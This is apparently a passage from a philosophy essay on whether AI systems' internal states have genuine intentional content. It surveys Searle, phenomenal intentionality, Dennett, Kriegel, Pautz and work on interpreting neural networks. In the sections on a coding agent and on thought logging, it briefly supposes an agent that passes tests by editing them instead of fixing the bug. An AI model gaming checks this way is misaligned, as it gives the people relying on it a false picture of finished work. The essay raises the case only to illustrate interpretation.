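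6. The only possible source is the aspectual shape it would have if it were conscious.
7. So the belief could be conscious, and the same goes for every other unconscious intentional state.

Searle concludes that every intentional state is conscious or potentially conscious, a claim known as the connection principle. If he is right, much of what cognitive scientists study would lack intentional content, including rules of grammar and stages of visual processing that nobody can become aware of. These processes would occur in the brain without representing anything.

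Fodor and Lepore complain in *What Is The Connection Principle?* that Searle's only argument is that he can't think of anything else that would distinguish original intentionality from a fake. This is a fair criticism of step 6, which depends on having considered every alternative. Step 4 is just as open to doubt, because neurons have causal and historical relations to things outside the head, and tracking theorists have spent decades trying to explain aspectual shape in terms of such relations. Searle's best evidence that they will fail is the rabbit problem.

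Fodor and Lepore also ask what "potentially conscious" means. Kriegel points out that if any possibility counts, the principle excludes nothing, because it is arguably possible in the widest sense for an amoeba to be conscious. He suggests that a state is potentially conscious if the laws of psychology allow it to be conscious. This gives the principle some content for humans, but it is hard to apply to a language model, since nobody knows which psychological laws, if any, govern one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), Fodor and Lepore conclude that no reading makes the principle both plausible and a threat to cognitive science.

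The encyclopedia reports two further objections. Martin Davies argues that Searle may be right about one kind of intentionality, but that cognitive science uses other kinds that do not depend on consciousness. Robert Van Gulick argues that Searle's notion of aspectual shape already contains the notion of consciousness. If an aspectual shape is a way in which something appears to someone, then only consciousness can supply it, but step 2 begs the question. If it only means representing Venus in one way and not another, consciousness may not be needed, since even a simple database can hold separate records for Hesperus and Phosphorus and let someone update one without changing the other.

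Van Gulick's objection seems to me the most damaging, because it means Searle needs a separate reason to think that aspectual shape requires a conscious subject. Davies's objection suggests that part of the dispute is about which phenomenon the term should apply to. In *Consciousness and accessibility*, Ned Block doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether deeply unconscious processes count as mental. But people who ask whether an AI system really means anything usually do care, so it is harder to set aside the question of what to call such processes.

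### Three versions of the theory

Searle was an early defender of the phenomenal intentionality theory, whose central notion is an intentional state that consists in having an experience. Someone who has a visual experience as of a red cube thereby represents a red cube, and no interpreter or causal history has to add anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three versions:

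- Strong: all intentional states are of this kind.
- Moderate: all intentional states either are of this kind or get their content at least partly from states that are.
- Weak: some intentional states are of this kind.

Mendelovici and Bourget call the moderate version "strong" and the strong version "extreme". Few philosophers accept the strong version, though David Pitt, Katalin Farkas and Mendelovici have defended it. Most supporters of the theory hold the moderate version, which I will call "the phenomenal theory". The weak version allows a tracking theory to be true of every state that doesn't consist in experience, so it has no consequences for an unconscious machine.

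The definitions also cover only intentional states that actually exist. Some causal theorists allow that beings very unlike us could have a different kind of intentionality, and a phenomenal theorist can likewise allow for possible minds whose intentionality has nothing to do with consciousness. The theory therefore applies to today's language models, but ruling out unconscious intentionality in every machine anyone could build requires a stronger thesis.

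Terry Horgan and John Tienson defended the theory in 2002 with two theses. The first, which they called the intentionality of phenomenology, is that experiences such as seeing colours have contents that are inseparable from how they feel. For example, someone who sees a red pen on a table experiences the red as a property of an object at a certain place in a room, not as a patch of sensation. The second, the phenomenology of intentionality, is that conscious beliefs and desires have a feel that is inseparable from their content.

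They then imagined two creatures that have exactly the same experiences throughout their lives. Because experiences carry content, the creatures perceive the same kinds of scenes. The creatures also share the experience of accepting some of what they perceive as true, so they have the same perceptual beliefs. There is also something it is like to wonder whether to cook meatloaf for dinner, so the creatures share many thoughts that aren't about their surroundings. If the argument works, it establishes only the weak version, because some states might get their content in another way.

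Horgan, Tienson and George Graham also appeal to a brain in a vat, an exact duplicate of someone's brain that a computer supplies with the same stimulation. When the person believes she is lying on a beach sipping a frappé, the brain seems to believe this too, though falsely. This is hard to reconcile with a theory that explains thoughts about beaches by causal links to beaches. Robert Wilson replies that these intuitions are products of theory, and that opponents of the phenomenal theory are unlikely to share them.

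### Whether thoughts have a feel of their own

The boldest argument for the phenomenal theory starts from the problem of rabbits and quus. People do think about rabbits and mean addition by "plus". But a Martian who knew every physical fact about Earth could not work out from those facts whether we were thinking about rabbits or undetached rabbit parts. Causes, functions and dispositions therefore don't settle what we think. Thinking about rabbits feels different from thinking about rabbit parts, so experience can settle it.

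The last step requires what philosophers call cognitive phenomenology, an experience of thinking that goes beyond mental images, inner speech, bodily sensations and emotions. The step also requires this experience to differ between thoughts in a way that matches their contents. A general feeling of understanding wouldn't be enough, because it could accompany both a thought about rabbits and a thought about rabbit parts.

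Supporters argue for cognitive phenomenology with pairs of cases that seem to look and sound the same but differ in content. Horgan and Tienson use the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring", which can be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. The words sound the same in one's head, but the two readings seem to feel different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case from Kriegel's later work in which a passage describes a faraway war in one language but, with the same spelling and sound, tells a children's bedtime story in another. Speakers of the two languages would have very different experiences on hearing it.

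Critics say that these differences are sensory. Someone who reads the sentence about relatives one way may picture a long drive, and someone who reads it the other way may picture an aunt on the sofa. Mendelovici describes a case that avoids much of this problem. A figure with a thousand sides and one with a million sides both look like circles. Suppose someone mistakenly uses "megagon", the word for the million-sided figure, to mean the thousand-sided one. That person and someone who uses the word correctly could have the same image and the same inner speech while thinking about different shapes. If their experiences still differed, the difference would have to come from the thoughts. But the case doesn't show that their experiences would differ, and it's not obvious to me that they would.

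As an experiment, Wilson thought that George Bush was President of the United States, and the thought came with sights and sounds from one of Bush's speeches. After a break, he had the same thought again, but nothing about the experience was distinctly Bush-like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a phenomenal theorist can allow different experiences to determine the same content. This answers Wilson if some other experience made his second thought a thought about Bush. If none did, the thought had its content without help from his experience at the time.

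Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet instead look for an explanatory gap. Even a complete description of the brain seems to leave unexplained why pain feels as it does. They think there is no similar gap for thought, and conclude that thought has no phenomenology of its own. Alvin Goldman argues that it does, because someone who had never experienced doubt would learn something new on first doubting, just as someone who had never seen colours would on first seeing red. Introspection hasn't resolved the dispute, because people on each side report that their own experience supports them.

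Even if supporters are right that thoughts have a feel of their own, their examples do not show that this feel is specific enough to fix what a thought is about. People can tell the two readings of "Visiting relatives can be boring" apart, but nobody has shown that the thought of a rabbit has a feel that excludes its undetached parts. Quus is a harder case. Kripke considered whether meaning addition is a distinctive experience, and objected that nobody could work out from a feeling how to answer a sum they had never considered. Some phenomenal theorists, including Brian Loar, Bourget and Mendelovici, agree that the experience of thinking is too thin to determine everything we ordinarily say people think. They have to explain the rest in some other way or deny that it exists.

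### Beliefs that nobody is thinking about

A person who believes that monkeys like bananas goes on believing it while doing their taxes. Such standing beliefs seem to have content but no conscious feel. Galen Strawson, Pitt and Mendelovici deny that these beliefs have content. In their view, the person is only disposed to have conscious thoughts about monkeys and bananas, and those thoughts have the content. Searle agreed that a standing belief is such a disposition, but said the belief gets its content from the conscious thoughts it would produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests this disagreement may be partly about words.

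Christopher Peacocke raised a problem for explaining beliefs by dispositions to have conscious thoughts. A man might sincerely deny being sexist, and have only fair-minded conscious thoughts about women, but plainly behave in sexist ways. We would naturally say that he has unconscious sexist beliefs, although he is disposed to think the opposite. His beliefs therefore seem to depend on his behaviour as well as on what he would consciously think, and machines exhibit behaviour too.

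Early visual processing is a harder case for the theory because it isn't disposed to become conscious. Searle and Mendelovici deny that it has content. Mendelovici adds that this need not conflict with cognitive science, since everyone agrees that these states track things, help produce behaviour, and are useful to treat as representations. Horgan and Tienson, by contrast, allow some unconscious states to get content from their functional relations to conscious ones. Bourget supports this kind of view by observing that the systems responsible for low-level processing don't seem to represent anything when we imagine them outside the organism. Bourget and Pitt also suggest that some unconscious states may be experiences the person isn't aware of having.

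An unconscious language model would be like a visual system outside an organism. Its vectors might track Venus and help produce true sentences about it, but they couldn't get content from the model's conscious thoughts, because it would have none. They might instead get content from people's conscious thoughts. Kriegel later proposed that an unconscious state has whatever content an ideal interpreter would ascribe to it. A state could meet this condition without belonging to a conscious being, though its content would still be derived.

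Kriegel distinguishes informational content from full intentional content. In his example, a fish detects a whale and flees. The information in the fish's brain may not distinguish whales from undetached whale parts, but it still explains why the fish flees. Kriegel discusses, without endorsing, a view on which unconscious states have only informational content. A defender of that view can accept that Othello-GPT has an internal board that explains its moves. The experiments on language models therefore don't refute the phenomenal theory. They show that a system can carry and use information, but the theory's supporters say aboutness requires more.

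### Whether the theory is naturalistic

Kriegel asks whether a naturalist can accept that intentionality depends on consciousness, and he thinks Searle's argument gives naturalists no reason to. According to that argument, nothing about Ava's neurons makes her unconscious belief represent Venus as the evening star. Kriegel asks what makes the belief represent Venus that way once it becomes conscious. If it is a natural relation between her brain and the planet, the same relation could presumably hold while the belief was unconscious. If it is something outside nature, naturalism is false.

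Searle, who called his position biological naturalism, could answer that what is missing is the brain process that makes the belief conscious. That process would be natural and would be absent while Ava slept. But he would then have to give up the claim that nothing about neurons determines how a belief represents its object, and a critic could ask why only that process would suffice.

Kriegel prefers an argument by Colin McGinn. A conscious experience of a laptop represents the laptop and also presents it to someone. Unconscious perception represents the laptop without presenting it to anyone, as tracks in the snow record where a thief went even if nobody notices them. McGinn suggests that only states that present their objects to a subject have original intentionality. Causal theories could explain how an experience represents the laptop, and science might one day explain how it presents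 the laptop to someone. McGinn doubts that humans will ever understand this, but his argument doesn't depend on that doubt, because unconscious states would present nothing to anyone whether or not science could explain how conscious states do it.

Being aware of one's own experience may already be a case of intentionality, in which case this argument can't explain where intentionality comes from. David Rosenthal holds that a state is conscious when its owner has another state, usually an unconscious one, that is about it. If he is right, consciousness depends on unconscious intentionality, and McGinn has the dependence backwards. Kriegel replies that we know this awareness first-hand, which would be odd if it were unconscious. He concludes that whether intentionality depends on consciousness is an open question, and one that naturalists can take seriously.

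Mendelovici and Bourget argue that naturalism may favour the phenomenal theory, which explains content by consciousness. They first consider whether consciousness consists of ordinary physical things. If it does, the theory is as naturalistic as any other. If it doesn't, the world contains more than mindless physical things and their combinations, so it would be a mistake to demand that every theory use only those. Either way, the appeal to consciousness is not itself a reason to reject the theory.

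They add that naturalists should also follow the evidence, and that tracking theories conflict with some of it. Some chemicals that differ only slightly from the sweetener aspartame taste very different from it, while many quite different chemicals taste bitter. So what we represent when we taste them doesn't seem to match what our taste receptors track. Similarly, purple looks like a mixture of other colours and blue doesn't, but nothing in the way surfaces reflect light corresponds to this difference. The phenomenal theory avoids the mismatch because it holds that we represent colours and tastes as we experience them.

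This is good evidence that tracking theories of perception are missing something. It is weaker evidence about abstract thought, where the feel of the state is in dispute. It also doesn't settle the case of a text-only language model, which has no taste receptors and may have no experiences to compare with what it tracks.

The determinacy argument makes the phenomenal theory harder to reconcile with naturalism. If the physical facts fixed our experiences, and our experiences fixed what we think, then the physical facts would fix what we think. According to the argument, they don't. Anyone who accepts it and agrees that experience fixes content must therefore hold that the physical facts don't fix our experiences, which is a form of dualism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the phenomenal theory does not entail dualism by itself, and that Adam Pautz, who supports the theory,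 objects to the determinacy argument for related reasons. A physicalist can make the weaker claim that no tracking theory so far has explained determinate content. That is easier to defend, but it allows that a better tracking theory might explain it.

### What follows for AI systems

On the phenomenal theory, if a language model isn't conscious, its states have no original intentionality, and "The morning star is Venus" has only the kind of meaning it has in an almanac. Even if the model is conscious, it may not be thinking about Venus. Its experiences would have to be of the right kind, or have the right relations to the states that produce the sentence. For example, a model whose only experience was a faint hum would not be thinking about Venus.

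The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that consciousness might consist in tracking or in the roles that states play, in which case the phenomenal theory and one of its rivals would both be true. A computer with the right organisation would then be conscious and could have original content, whatever its materials. Chalmers supports this kind of view by imagining a person whose neurons are replaced one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person would behave as before, and Chalmers finds it implausible that their experience would vanish.

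A person who takes this view can't also use the determinacy argument against machines, since on that argument functional facts don't fix content. The view also doesn't show that present language models are conscious. Their organisation is very different from a brain's, and someone would have to say which parts of a brain's organisation matter for consciousness.

As of 2026, there is no agreed theory of consciousness that could settle whether any AI system is conscious. Behaviour can't settle it either, because theories disagree about whether a system could behave exactly like a person and have no experience. A system's descriptions of itself are no better as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2024 ChatGPT said yes when asked whether it understood English words, but later, when asked about Searle, denied having genuine comprehension. People have written both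 kinds of answer many times, so training on their text could explain either one.

Searle's critics object that if a conscious speaker and an unconscious one behaved identically, evolution could not have favoured the conscious one, and nobody could tell which of them really understood English. Searle would reply that how we find out whether someone understands is a separate question from what understanding is. Dennett thinks it is a mistake to emphasise first-person experience. In his view, a machine has all the intentionality there is to have if we can predict what it does by treating it as a believer.

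## Content from interpretation

If Dennett is right, a state gets its content from an interpretation that makes good sense of what the whole system does, not from the state's history or anyone's experience. On this view, a state has a certain content because a suitable interpreter would assign it that content, and the interpreter can be someone else. People easily confuse this with the idea that having intentionality means being able to interpret signs oneself. A weather map has content because people interpret it, but unlike a forecaster, it can't interpret signs itself.

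### Radical interpretation

In 1973 Donald Davidson asked what someone would have to know to interpret a stranger's speech without already knowing the stranger's language or beliefs. The question grew out of Quine's story about the linguist and the rabbit. Quine's linguist wanted a translation, which pairs sentences of one language with sentences of another, but a person can know that two sentences match without knowing what either means. Davidson wanted the interpreter to be able to say under what conditions each of the stranger's sentences is true.

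The interpreter's evidence is which sentences the speaker holds true and in what circumstances. Suppose German speakers accept "Es regnet" when it is raining near them and reject it when it isn't. The interpreter may conjecture that the sentence is true if and only if it is raining near the speaker, then test the conjecture on other sentences that share its parts. We can often tell that someone accepts a sentence before we know what it means, so using this evidence doesn't require already knowing the sentence's meaning.

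However, which sentences a person accepts depends on both what the sentences mean and what the person believes. If someone accepts "Es regnet" on a dry day, either the sentence doesn't mean that it is raining or the speaker is wrong about the weather. Davidson separated meaning from belief with a principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right, and works out the meanings on that basis. Interpretation requires some such assumption, because otherwise any sentence could mean anything, provided the speaker had strange enough beliefs. The speaker on the dry day may still be mistaken, perhaps because a sprinkler is wetting the window, but the interpreter can recognise the mistake only if the speaker's other beliefs are mostly true.

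*Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* explains that Davidson asked what evidence would be enough for an interpreter, while David Lewis, in 1974, asked how the physical facts about a person determine what that person believes, wants and means. Lewis's evidence therefore included every physical fact, even facts about the brain that no ordinary observer would have. Unlike Davidson's, his principle of charity favours interpretations on which people believe and want what they ought to, given their upbringing and experience. A child whom everyone has told that the sun goes round the earth, for example, ought to believe it. A companion principle requires people's beliefs and desires to give them good reasons for what they do. Lewis also applied the method to creatures without language, whereas Davidson thought that only speakers have beliefs.

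Lewis's version doesn't require anyone to do any interpreting. Davidson wanted an interpreter with ordinary human powers because people communicate meanings, and so the evidence for those meanings must be available to ordinary people. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* responds that it would be absurd to deny that bees see ultraviolet light just because we can't detect it with the naked eye. The interpreter therefore needs some knowledge of optics, and once theoretical knowledge counts as evidence, there is no principled limit on how much the interpreter may know. The interpreter ends up omniscient, and "what an interpreter would say" becomes shorthand for the interpretation that best fits all the facts.

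Several interpretations may fit all the facts equally well. The network that adds modulo 113 has 112 readings on which all its answers are right, so the principle of charity doesn't determine which is correct. Lewis later proposed that some properties are more natural than others and that, other things being equal, we think and talk about the more natural ones. Addition is more natural than quus, so people mean addition. But Lewis took his perfectly natural properties from physics, and few of our thoughts are about anything so basic. Noam Chomsky observed that we call what is in the sea "water" but don't call tea "water", even though a cup of tea contains far less besides H₂O. The difference seems to depend on human interests.

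That raises the question of whose interests count. A lion's thoughts should presumably be about what matters to lions, regardless of what matters to the interpreter. John Hawthorne has suggested that every agent has an interest in truth, since anyone interested in whether it will rain is thereby interested in whether it is true that it will rain. This shared interest may explain why an interpreter can look for truth in any creature's beliefs without imposing human tastes on it, but it doesn't help to distinguish water from tea.

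### The intentional stance

Suppose someone asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to fix a calendar that shows the wrong dates. The agent reads an error report, opens the file that handles dates, changes a line and runs the tests again. In principle, one could predict all this from the physics of the chips, which Dennett called the physical stance. One could also predict parts of it from what the components are designed to do, as we expect an alarm clock to ring without knowing what is inside. Dennett called this the design stance. Neither stance helps much in predicting which file the agent will open.

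The intentional stance is more useful. We work out what the agent ought to believe, given what it has read, and what it ought to want, given its task. We then predict that it will do what is rational in light of both. For example, if it believes that the fault is in the dates file and wants to repair the calendar, we predict that it will open that file. According to Dennett, any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way is a believer, and there is no further fact about whether it really has beliefs.

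Critics object that this makes belief depend on the predictor's limitations, since a being that could calculate the path of every particle would not need to mention beliefs. Dennett replied that such a being would miss something real. In 1991 he compared beliefs to patterns in data. On his account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more compact than an item-by-item list, and that description exists whether or not anyone needs it.

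*Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* reports another objection, from Robert Williams. If what I believe depends on your projects and beliefs, and yours depend on someone else's, the result is "a morass of circularities". Williams concludes that Dennett was describing how we ascribe beliefs, not what beliefs are. But if beliefs are patterns in behaviour, no particular interpreter's projects determine them, and the circle doesn't arise in this form. The drawback, which Dennett was willing to accept, is that when two patterns fit equally well, there is no fact about which belief the system has.

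In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) argues against the common view that the workings of a language model rule out beliefs. He distinguishes "deep" psychological concepts, which are sensitive to how a system works inside, from "shallow" ones, such as belief and desire, which are much less sensitive to it. Like Millière and Buckner, he denies that an account of how a system works makes psychological descriptions of it redundant. He suggests that language models may deserve limited attributions of belief, as a matter of degree. He leaves open whether they have content in any stronger sense than psychologists use when they ascribe content to explain behaviour.

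Actual interpreters are poor judges, however. Shevlin cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third of whom said they had at some point believed their chatbot to be conscious. They seemed to be responding mainly to behaviour such as a gradual change of tone or an unprompted question. Companies also design chatbots to seem human. If users' judgments determined which mental states a system has, a company could give its product a mind by making it seem more human. A theory that appeals to an interpreter therefore needs one who is much harder to fool than real users are.

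### Kriegel's ideal interpreter

Kriegel combines interpretation with the view that content comes from consciousness. Conscious states, in his view, have content of their own. For every other state, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his proposal as a biconditional, which in slightly simpler words is:

A non-phenomenal state s has the derived content C if and only if an ideal interpreter is disposed to ascribe C to s.

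An ideal interpreter is perfectly rational and knows every fact about the world, including facts about everyone's experiences, except facts about derived content. If she already knew those, the theory would be trivial. She has to work them out from facts about behaviour, brains or circuits, surroundings and conscious thoughts.

Kriegel compares this with Searle's account in *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*. For Searle, unconscious beliefs get their content from the conscious thoughts they could become. Words and pictures could never become conscious, so he needs a second explanation for them. Kriegel uses a single explanation, that unconscious beliefs, sentences and portraits all have the content that the best conscious interpretation would give them. On his account, an unconscious machine's internal states can therefore have content, though only derived content.

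The ideal interpreter is hypothetical, so on this account the content of an actual state depends on what a merely possible being would think. That is not absurd in itself, since a vase that is never dropped can still be fragile, in that it would break if dropped. But the vase would break because of its structure, which suggests that a state's content likewise rests on whatever facts would guide the interpreter. If those facts are enough to lead her to one interpretation, it is unclear what her consciousness contributes.

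Kriegel might say that the facts about an unconscious state don't distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts, whereas the interpreter's conscious thought does. Her own thought about rabbits may well be determinate, but she still has to decide which thought to ascribe. If no fact about the state favours rabbits, being perfectly rational won't help her decide, and two ideal interpreters might ascribe different contents to the same state. Unless something in the definition rules this out, the state has both contents or neither.

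Adam Pautz also combines interpretation with consciousness, but the experiences that matter in his theory are the agent's own. He holds that a person's sensory experiences, together with their causal roles, determine what it is rational for that person to believe. For example, someone who has an experience as of a red ball has a reason to believe that there is a red ball. As in Lewis's theory, what it is rational to believe then helps determine what the person does believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a consciousness-based best-systems theory. It explains only what the encyclopedia calls narrow content, the part that two people with exactly the same experiences would share even if they lived in different surroundings. Causal links to the surroundings determine the rest.

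This theory doesn't need thoughts to have a special feel. In *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, Pautz imagines a community exactly like ours in its physical make-up, language and sensory experiences, but whose thoughts have no such feel. Supporters of the determinacy argument would have to show that these people's thoughts are much less determinate than ours, and he thinks they haven't. It is less clear how sensory experience could rule out a function that differs from addition only for numbers too long for anyone to compute. Pautz regards this limit on what people can compute as the main problem that Kripke raised for physicalists. Lewis's natural properties might help, but then they, rather than experience, would rule out the function.

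### Four verdicts on one coding agent

Suppose the coding agent isn't conscious. After it reads the error report, its network is in an internal state, S, which leads the agent to open the dates file. Does S have the content that the fault is in the dates file?

Dennett would say that the agent has this belief if treating it as having the belief is part of a successful strategy for predicting its behavior. He would mean "believes" in the same sense as when he says that a human programmer believes the same thing.

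Kriegel's answer depends on how the ideal interpreter would interpret S. She would very likely ascribe some such content to it, since S carries information about the file and guides sensible action. But that content would be derived, whereas a programmer who consciously thinks that the fault is in the dates file has a thought with content of its own.

On Pautz's theory, interpretation cannot give S a content, because the agent has received a report but has no experience that gives it a reason to believe anything, and so there are no facts about what is rational for it that could supply the content. S may still track the fault as tracking theories describe. Pautz's theory explains the beliefs of conscious beings, and he could allow some other kind of content in machines, but S would not have content in the way our beliefs do.

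Searle would deny that S has any content, since S could never become conscious. He accepted that people attribute content to machines, and called this "as-if" intentionality, like saying that a lawn is thirsty. If the agent then prints "Fixed the date bug", the words get their meaning from how English speakers use them.

Suppose we aren't sure whether the agent wants the calendar to work or only wants the tests to pass. The two hypotheses predict different behaviour only when the agent could pass the tests by editing them instead of the calendar. For Dennett, what the agent would do in such cases determines what it wants, and if the hypotheses predicted the same behaviour in every possible case, there would be no fact about which was true. Kriegel's interpreter can also examine the agent's internal workings. If a second agent behaved identically but took every action from a gigantic table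 of stored responses, she would know about the table and might refuse to ascribe beliefs to that agent. Someone who looks only for patterns in behaviour would have to treat the two agents alike.

Neither change would affect Pautz's verdict or Searle's. Suppose instead that the agent has visual experiences of the text on the screen but still could never become conscious of S. On Pautz's theory, if those experiences make it rational to believe that the fault is in the dates file, and S plays the part of that belief, S can have that content. Searle would still say no, because he requires S itself to be potentially conscious.

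So researchers who study the agent's behaviour and circuits could settle which content Dennett and Kriegel should ascribe to S, but not whether Kriegel is right to call that content derived. He and Dennett could agree on every prediction about the agent and still disagree about this, because they disagree about the programmer. Dennett thinks the programmer's thoughts have no underived content either.

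### What interprets the interpreter

So far we have considered how others interpret the agent. But suppose the agent writes itself a note, "The fault is in the dates file", and reads it an hour later, when its other records of the task are gone, then opens the right file. No map does anything like that, and the agent might seem to have interpreted a sign.

Kriegel distinguishes representing something from representing it to someone. The rings in a tree trunk represent the tree's age to a botanist, but only because the botanist has a separate mental representation of what the rings indicate. If all signs work like this, there is a regress:

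1. A sign has content only if something interprets it.
2. To interpret a sign is to be in a state with content, such as taking the rings to show that the tree is eighty years old.
3. That state is itself a sign, so it has content only if something else interprets it.

The series of interpreters never ends, so if each must get its content from the next, none has any. Adding an inner reader to the head or the computer only adds another sign to interpret. At least one of the three steps must therefore be false.

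A defender of consciousness can reject the third step by appealing to McGinn's idea that an experience presents its object to the person who has it. If so, the regress ends with the first conscious state, and the agent's note is a sign with no reader inside the machine. Kriegel concedes that it is hard to find a clear argument in the literature that only conscious states present their objects in this way. He thinks the claim's appeal comes mostly from attending to experience.

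Kriegel also considers an alternative from Millikan, who holds that a state represents something to the systems that use it. A frog's visual state, for example, represents food to the mechanisms that control its tongue. On this view, the agent's note would represent the fault to whatever part of the network uses it. Kriegel doubts that this is the same phenomenon, because a person's experience presents something to the person, not to a mechanism inside the person, and does so while it occurs, whereas being available for use is only a disposition. A theorist who doesn't already give consciousness a special role might reply that these are two kinds of representation and that only one of them needs a conscious subject.

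Those who look to patterns of behaviour reject the second step. Wittgenstein held that there must be a way of following a rule that isn't an interpretation of it, or else every interpretation would need another. A person who reads "Exit" and walks to the door doesn't usually form a theory about the sign first. On this view, the walking is a response to the sign's meaning because of how it fits with everything else the person does. Dennett added that we can explain a clever interpreter as a team of less clever ones, each of those as a team of simpler ones, and so on down to parts so simple that a machine can replace them. For example, the part of a language model that splits text into tokens doesn't interpret anything, but it contributes to a system that may interpret the text.

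Kriegel describes Dennett's view as a limiting case, in which intentional states derive their content from one another and none is the original source. Critics may object that this leads to a regress, since no state has content of its own for the others to derive theirs from. Dennett can reply that the regress ends in natural selection, which represents nothing itself but produces creatures worth interpreting. This reply works if behaviour can be enough for content. Those who deny that it can will say that the simplest parts have no content to pass on.

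### Von Neumann's way out of a similar regress

A mechanism might also stop the regress by being its own interpreter. The philosopher and physicist Jochen Szangolies has tried to design one using John von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing machines. Reproduction once seemed to involve a regress too. If an organism reproduces because it contains a tiny copy of itself, that copy must contain a tinier one, and so on for every future generation.

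Von Neumann replaced the tiny copy with a blueprint. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes his machine as having three working parts. A constructor A builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier B duplicates the blueprint, and a controller C runs them in turn. If φ(X) is the blueprint of a machine X, and the arrow means "produces", then:

A + φ(X) → X
B + φ(X) → φ(X)
A + B + C + φ(X) → X + φ(X)

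Now let X be the machine A + B + C itself:

A + B + C + φ(A + B + C) → A + B + C + φ(A + B + C)

The offspring has its own blueprint and can repeat the process. The blueprint doesn't have to contain a description of itself, because the constructor follows it as a set of instructions, while the copier duplicates it without following it.

Szangolies proposes that a brain contains patterns of activity that reproduce in this way. A pattern's meaning to another pattern is whatever it causes that pattern to build, so a pattern that builds a copy of itself means something to itself and needs no outside interpreter. On its own, this would let the pattern represent only itself. But if the sight of an apple alters the blueprint, the next generation contains a trace of the apple, which can make the agent reach out and take it. In the original version of the theory, the pattern is about whatever has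 to be there for the action to succeed.

That condition is too loose on its own. Making apple sauce requires an apple, but it also requires a working stove, so the pattern might be about the stove. Szangolies has suggested also requiring that the object set off the pattern. This rules out the stove, which doesn't set off the pattern. An oddly shaped pear might set it off, but is ruled out by the original condition because it wouldn't make apple sauce. The apple meets both conditions, but so do undetached apple parts. Szangolies accepts that his theory, like others, has trouble with such cases, though he was mainly trying to address the regress.

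Szangolies's proposal stops the regress only if building something from a blueprint counts as interpreting it. Living cells read and copy DNA in much the same way, but few people think a bacterium understands its genes. Szangolies warns that making a program print "Socrates is mortal" doesn't create anyone who believes it. In later work, he adds that a self-reading pattern has access to its own intrinsic properties, those it has apart from its relations to other things, and he identifies this access with experience. The later theory therefore relies on consciousness as well as a mechanism.

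Current coding agents don't contain self-building patterns of this kind. The agent's note changes what the model does next, but it doesn't rebuild the model. If the agent interprets its note, a better explanation is that its use of the note fits a wider pattern of sensible behaviour.

### Interpreting AI systems in practice

People who rely on AI systems have to interpret them before these debates are settled. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a neural network called SmartCredit that gives Lucie a credit score of 550, after which her bank refuses her a mortgage. Lucie asks what makes 550 an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's calculations, which don't help. Cappelen and Dever think this is the wrong place to look, because they argue that content depends on relations between a system and its surroundings. Similarly, nobody could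 discover why a banknote is valuable by examining its molecules, because its value depends on how people use it.

Existing theories of such relations mostly describe humans. In Kripke's account of names, for instance, someone first gives a thing a name, and later speakers intend to use the name as others did. SmartCredit has no such intentions. Cappelen and Dever propose that training instead ties its output to the property of being high risk, because programmers label past borrowers as high or low risk and score the network's answers against those labels. But suppose a programmer wrongly labels three reliable borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. The output might then mean "high risk", or it might mean "high risk or one of A, B and C".

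They adapt a principle of charity from Timothy Williamson to choose between theories that give different answers. In his example, Alex thinks he can read character from faces. He looks at Bea and says she has three traits, none of which she has. By chance, Ceres, a stranger in New Zealand, has all three. If charity meant maximising true beliefs, Alex's "she" would refer to Ceres, which is plainly wrong. Williamson says we should maximise knowledge instead. Alex can see that Bea is in front of him, so he knows at least that about her, and he knows nothing about Ceres.

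Williamson's principle concerns the knowledge of the person we are interpreting. Cappelen and Dever replace this with the knowledge of the interpreter, because we ascribe content to AI systems to learn things from them. Their principle favours a theory on which 550 means "high risk", since the bank would learn less from the longer reading. The interpreter's interest in knowledge helps select the theory, and the network's training history then determines the content, so the interpreter doesn't assign meanings to outputs one by one.

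Cappelen and Dever admit that AI systems with interests of their own might prefer a principle that maximised their own knowledge, or even their power. This raises the problem about lions again. If SmartCredit had a point of view, it would be odd for its content to depend on what is useful to a bank. For a tool without a point of view, Cappelen and Dever's principle is reasonable, but the resulting content looks much like that of a map, which is also made for its users. They set aside the question of consciousness and apply their theory only to outputs, leaving internal states for later.

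Much research on neural networks looks for internal representations of concepts, such as an activity pattern that appears whenever the text concerns a certain bridge. Finding this pattern doesn't show whether the system believes that the bridge is safe, wants it to be safe or is merely considering the possibility. In *Propositional Interpretability in AI* (2025), David Chalmers argues that researchers should also try to identify propositional attitudes, such as beliefs, desires and degrees of confidence, each directed at a complete proposition. The ambitious form of this project, which he calls thought logging, would record all of a system's relevant attitudes over time. A log of the coding agent might include its belief that the fault is in the dates file and its goal of passing the tests whether or not the calendar works.

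Interpreting a neural network is radical interpretation with much better evidence. Davidson's interpreter had only a speaker's words and circumstances, while researchers can record a network's entire internal activity and rerun it with changes. But Lewis's question remains, because even a complete record still has to be interpreted. Someone who wanted to log a network's beliefs would need to say what makes a state a belief about the dates file.

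One practical way to interpret a network is to train a second language model to take the network's internal activity as input and describe it in English. The second model can be wrong about what a state represents, so its descriptions can't give the state its content, just as a user's impression of a chatbot can't.

Researchers can check a description by altering the activity it describes and seeing whether the behaviour changes as predicted. If the tool's description is that the agent has located the fault in the dates file, changing the relevant activity should send the agent to a different file. Dennett could accept many such successes as evidence of belief, and Kriegel could treat them as evidence of what an ideal interpreter would say. Searle would regard them as evidence about a mechanism.

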